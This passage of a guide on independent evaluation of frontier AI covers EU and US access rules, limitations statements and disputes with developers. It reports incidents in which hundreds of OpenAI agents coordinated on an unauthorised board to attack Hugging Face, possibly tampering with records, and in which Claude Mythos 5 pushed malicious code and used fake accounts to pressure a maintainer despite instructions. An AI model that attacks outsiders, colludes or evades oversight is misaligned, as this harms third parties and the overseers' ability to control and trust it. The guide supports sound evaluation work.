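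The European Commission can first demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. Article 92 also allows it to evaluate the most capable models to investigate serious risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests, and may demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code.

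A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must protect trade secrets, so readers may learn the Commission's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence. Four months is too short to judge how willing the Commission will be to use these powers.

An outside evaluator cannot invoke Article 92, but can send a finding to the Commission's AI Office or try to interest the scientific panel. If the finding is a failure that can be reproduced in the public product, it might lead the Commission to examine the model with far better access. A developer that has already complained that the evaluator could not see enough would have trouble explaining why the Commission should not examine the model.

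Signatories to the Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, though they choose the evaluators themselves. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable.

After release, signatories also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must avoid certain harms, such as misusing people's private data, and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

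This is the nearest thing to a safe harbour that leading AI developers have jointly accepted. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments, and Meta declined to sign. Each company sets its own criteria for who gets access, which weakens the commitments. An evaluator who is turned down should ask for the criteria and the reason in writing, because either could show whether the company is applying its commitment fairly.

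### American laws and bills

American states have so far relied more on disclosure than on access. According to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), a federal order of June 2026 allows the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but describes participation as voluntary. The table shows what the main state laws and congressional proposals would add. The entries for Congress are based on Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

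| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required, but developers must say how far third parties were involved in assessing risks |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
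| FRONTIER Act | Proposal in Congress | Evaluations under a new federal regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal in Congress | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. The developer can truthfully report that no outsider took part in the assessments and still comply. It may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. It must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, but the public does not see these summaries.

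California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, and New York's fines will reach the same amount for a first violation. Neither state penalises a developer for turning an evaluator away, because neither gives evaluators a right to test. Even where the fines apply, they are small for the largest companies. For a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is about 18 minutes of revenue, while the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $900 million.

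Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the public learns from these audits will depend on who selects the auditor, which internal records the auditor can open and how much of the report is published. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework could approve a company whose framework is weak.

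All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would do the most to secure access, because it would make hosting evaluators a legal duty rather than a promise that a company can later narrow, as Apollo says OpenAI did. Congress has not passed any of the three, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law.

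### Cost, security and expertise

Developers object that compulsory access would be expensive. It takes staff time and computing power, and a small company might struggle to prepare for several examinations a year. Lawmakers can exempt smaller companies. California's main duties and New York's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If supporting an audit cost $2 million, that would be less than 0.4% of such a company's revenue. The cost to evaluators may be the harder problem, because even with a right to data, they would need money for the people and computers to analyse it.

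The security objection is more serious. An examiner could leak a secret, and an agency that collected several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies. But a law can let examiners study a model without letting them take a copy. Examiners can work in the company's secure room or send their tests to an enclave, and the law could make those the default. It could also follow the Digital Services Act and require a company that cites security to propose another way to answer the examiner's question.

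Regulators may also lack the expertise to use the access they get. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission appoint outside experts, and GAO managed without a large AI laboratory by consulting people who knew about explosives and power grids. But judging an attack plan takes very different skills from finding out whether training taught a model to deceive its monitors. Many people with the second set of skills work for AI companies or may want to, so a regulator that hires them will need strict rules on conflicts of interest and enough money to compete for their time.

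## Writing up the finding and answering the developer's reply

Once testing ends, a regulator with full access and a researcher with an ordinary account both have to tell readers what the evidence supports and then respond to the company's reply. Much of that reply is predictable, so they can answer that part in the report itself.

### The limitations statement

A short statement near the top of the report should give the claim, the system tested, the evaluator's access, the evidence, what evidence was missing, and what would change the conclusion. The last item is especially useful in a dispute because the developer then knows in advance what it would have to show.

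A few sentences can be enough to explain what access the reviewers had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and that their review was relatively lightweight. They added that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Readers can tell from this that the three METR reviewers assessed Anthropic's written case and did not investigate the company.

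### What METR saw of the Hugging Face incident

In a large investigation, investigators need to state how much of the evidence they covered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does this for the Hugging Face break-in. About 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

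The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a search could easily miss agents that had helped in other ways. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped, so the total was about 1,300.

To estimate what was missing, METR's investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had small gaps, so METR put the share of activity it could see at "a bit over 90%". A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had traced 92 of the messages, for example, the 95% confidence interval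 would have run from about 85% to 96%.

The missing activity matters more for some conclusions than for others. It could hardly change the finding that hundreds of agents took part. METR also found no agent that had succeeded in altering its records after the fact, but a single success in the missing activity would disprove the conclusion that none had. METR therefore said it could not rule out such a success.

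METR could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request each set of data. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, its agents had probably gained enough access to edit it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These AI reviewers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice errors in it. One reviewer missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR warned that its anecdotes might therefore understate the agents' deception or exaggerate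 how well they coordinated. Some of the agents under investigation also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the reviewers had lied.

This is much more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes, because readers learn the likely direction of the errors. An evaluator who relies on AI reviewers can go further by having people recheck 100 randomly chosen AI judgments and publishing how many were wrong.

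OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis, and the outside assessment relied on OpenAI's records. Where the two reports agree, they therefore don't count as independent confirmations.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. Auditors rely less on the company's word at each higher level. These levels are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can see.

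The level matters most when the result is favourable. If a company passes an AAL-1 audit, readers know that the auditors found no serious problem in what they examined, but they still have to trust the company about the rest. METR spent six days at OpenAI on records that OpenAI supplied, which would probably fall near the bottom of the scale. A level can't replace a limitations statement, though, because two audits at the same level may cover different systems.

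*Frontier AI Auditing* assigns no level to a test of a public chatbot through an ordinary account, because it reserves the word "audit" for work with deep access to non-public information. Such a test can still establish a failure if the evaluator words the claim carefully.

### Twelve failures in 400 runs

In an invented example, an evaluator tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about gas leaks and carbon monoxide. It does so in 12 of 400 runs, or 3%. The limitations statement could look like this:

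| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot gave dangerous advice in 12 of 400 runs on questions about gas leaks and carbon monoxide, a rate of 3% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). |
| System | The free web version, from 2 to 6 March, on new accounts with web search on. |
| Access | Black-box only. The product did not display an exact version. |
| Evidence | 400 different questions, drawn at random from 5,000 that gas engineers wrote. The evaluator asked each one once, in a new conversation, and two engineers graded every answer. |
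| Missing evidence | How often users ask such questions, and how they word them. |
| What would change the conclusion | Proof that the engineers misgraded answers would change the rate. A much lower rate in a retest of a newer version would limit the claim to March. |

The interval accounts only for chance, and it would have to be much wider if the evaluator had asked 40 questions ten times each.

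"This chatbot puts 3% of its users in danger" would be an overclaim, because the evaluator measured the share of dangerous answers to one kind of question, which most users may never ask. Suppose the chatbot has 10 million users, and one in 1,000 of them asks a single such question each month. At a 3% failure rate, about 300 people a month would get dangerous advice, not the 300,000 that the overclaim implies. A company would be right to dispute the larger figure, and readers might then dismiss the 12 real failures too.

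### Three replies

The developer might first reply that the evaluator tested an old version. If so, it should say when it replaced that version, what it changed, and whether any customers still use the old one. The evaluator should provide its dated record of each test and offer to test the new version.

A small retest may not show whether the new version fails less often. If it failed in 6 of 400 runs, the rate would have halved, but a gap that large would occur by chance nearly a quarter of the time even if the two versions failed equally often. The evaluator would detect a real fall from 3% to 1% only about half the time with 400 runs on each version, and about nine times in ten with 1,000 on each.

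The company might also say the prompts were unusual. The evaluator should publish the results by type of question, or share them privately if the questions need to stay secret. Suppose 300 of the questions mentioned gas or carbon monoxide, and the chatbot failed on three. In the other 100, the user described a danger without recognising it, for instance by asking why the whole family gets headaches when the heating is on. The chatbot failed on nine of those.

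The company should then show what its users actually ask. If only 5% of the relevant questions in its logs are of the second type, the overall failure rate falls from 3% to about 1.4%, and the evaluator should publish that figure next to the original one. But the 9% failure rate on the second type doesn't change, with an interval of about 5% to 16%, and the users who ask those questions are the least likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

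Finally, the company might say that it found a lower rate in its internal data. Perhaps its software reviewed 50,000 conversations about household safety and flagged 100 as dangerous, or 0.2%. If only 2,500 of those conversations were about gas or carbon monoxide, and all 100 flags came from them, the rate for that topic would be 4%. The two sides would then agree, and the company's figure would be lower only because it had divided by all the household safety conversations.

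To support its figure, the company should provide the number of conversations on each topic, its grading rules, and a random sample that the evaluator can regrade. The evaluator should give the company its own grading rules and transcripts in return. If each side then grades 100 of the answers the other supplied, both will know whether they mean the same thing by "dangerous".

### A joint retest

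The company and the evaluator could settle most of this with a joint retest. If they agree to one on 10 April, the terms might be:

1. By 17 April, the company provides access to the March version and the current one. If it can no longer run the March version, the two sides compare the new results with the original ones.
2. The evaluator draws 1,000 unused questions from the engineers' list and puts them to both versions by 24 April.
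3. One grader from each side marks every answer without knowing which version produced it. An expert whom both sides accept settles disagreements.
4. Before the first run, both sides agree on what the results will mean. If the March version fails about 30 times, 15 or fewer failures by the current version would be good evidence of improvement, but 25 would not.
5. Both sides publish the result on 15 May, whatever it is. If the company misses its deadline, the evaluator keeps the original claim and reports that the company did not provide the versions. If the evaluator misses its own, the company can have an outside expert run the questions.

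Without a deadline, the company could keep negotiating until the version in dispute was obsolete.

### Two reports on the same incident

After the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the institute and Anthropic went further than a retest, and each published a full analysis. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Incident Report* acknowledged that the test conditions were "deliberately permissive".

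In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to test such agents safely and said it would investigate. It could have objected that ordinary customers don't get the model with its hacking filters off, but it didn't. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

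The two organisations published their analyses on 23 October. In most disputes the developer holds the records, but here the institute had run the test and held the transcripts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. The institute could read the models' full reasoning, but it had no detailed information about how Anthropic had trained them. It was also sharing the transcripts with METR for a third opinion.

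Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and that these had affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two analyses. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models compared and that newer models showed much less of this behaviour.

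The institute tested whether the model had made an honest mistake. It replayed the incident in a simulation and added to the model's notes up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even though it usually answered, when asked separately, that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

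They then built 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, but the institute can't rule out that the newer models realised they were being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher awareness in the newer models.

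Both explanations could be partly right, and each side has evidence the other needs. Anthropic could say what it changed in training and show how the model behaved before and after. The institute could repeat the test in scenarios that are harder to recognise, and it says it is working to make its simulations more realistic.

The institute also disclosed specific weaknesses in its work. It left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replayed incident because that model too often suspected a simulation. It warned that its 8% figure for Opus 4.8 might be too low because the model ran out of space in 153 of 200 runs. The institute had also made a mistake in some of the original tasks. According to XenoSpectrum, the instructions prohibited access to the network that the model needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that network anyway in seven of ten such runs. Anthropic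 could fairly ask for a separate count of those runs. But a critic would find it harder to use the mistake to discredit the rest of the work, because the institute disclosed it.

### When to correct, narrow or stand by a finding

An evaluator should correct a finding that was wrong when published, as developers sometimes have to do. In July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission while assembling records for METR.

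Anthropic explained the error and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. The new search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because a search that catches half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

In the gas-leak example, the company might show that four of the 12 "dangerous" answers were safe. The evaluator should then have the engineers recheck the other 388 answers under the same rules, because the company has no reason to point out failures that the graders missed. If the recheck finds no more failures, the evaluator should correct the rate to 2%, with an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%.

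If the evidence is sound but the claim covers too much, the evaluator should narrow the claim. For example, if the retest shows that the current version is safer, the claim should cover only the model as it was in March. The evaluator should change the headline and the summary as well as the limitations statement.

The evaluator should stand by the finding if the company answers a claim the evaluator never made or cites evidence that nobody outside can check. If the company repeats its 0.2% but won't say how many of the conversations were about gas, the evaluator has no reason to abandon the 3%. The evaluator should publish the company's full reply, along with its own request for the missing number and the date the deadline passed. It should also keep the offer of a retest open in case the company later provides the evidence.
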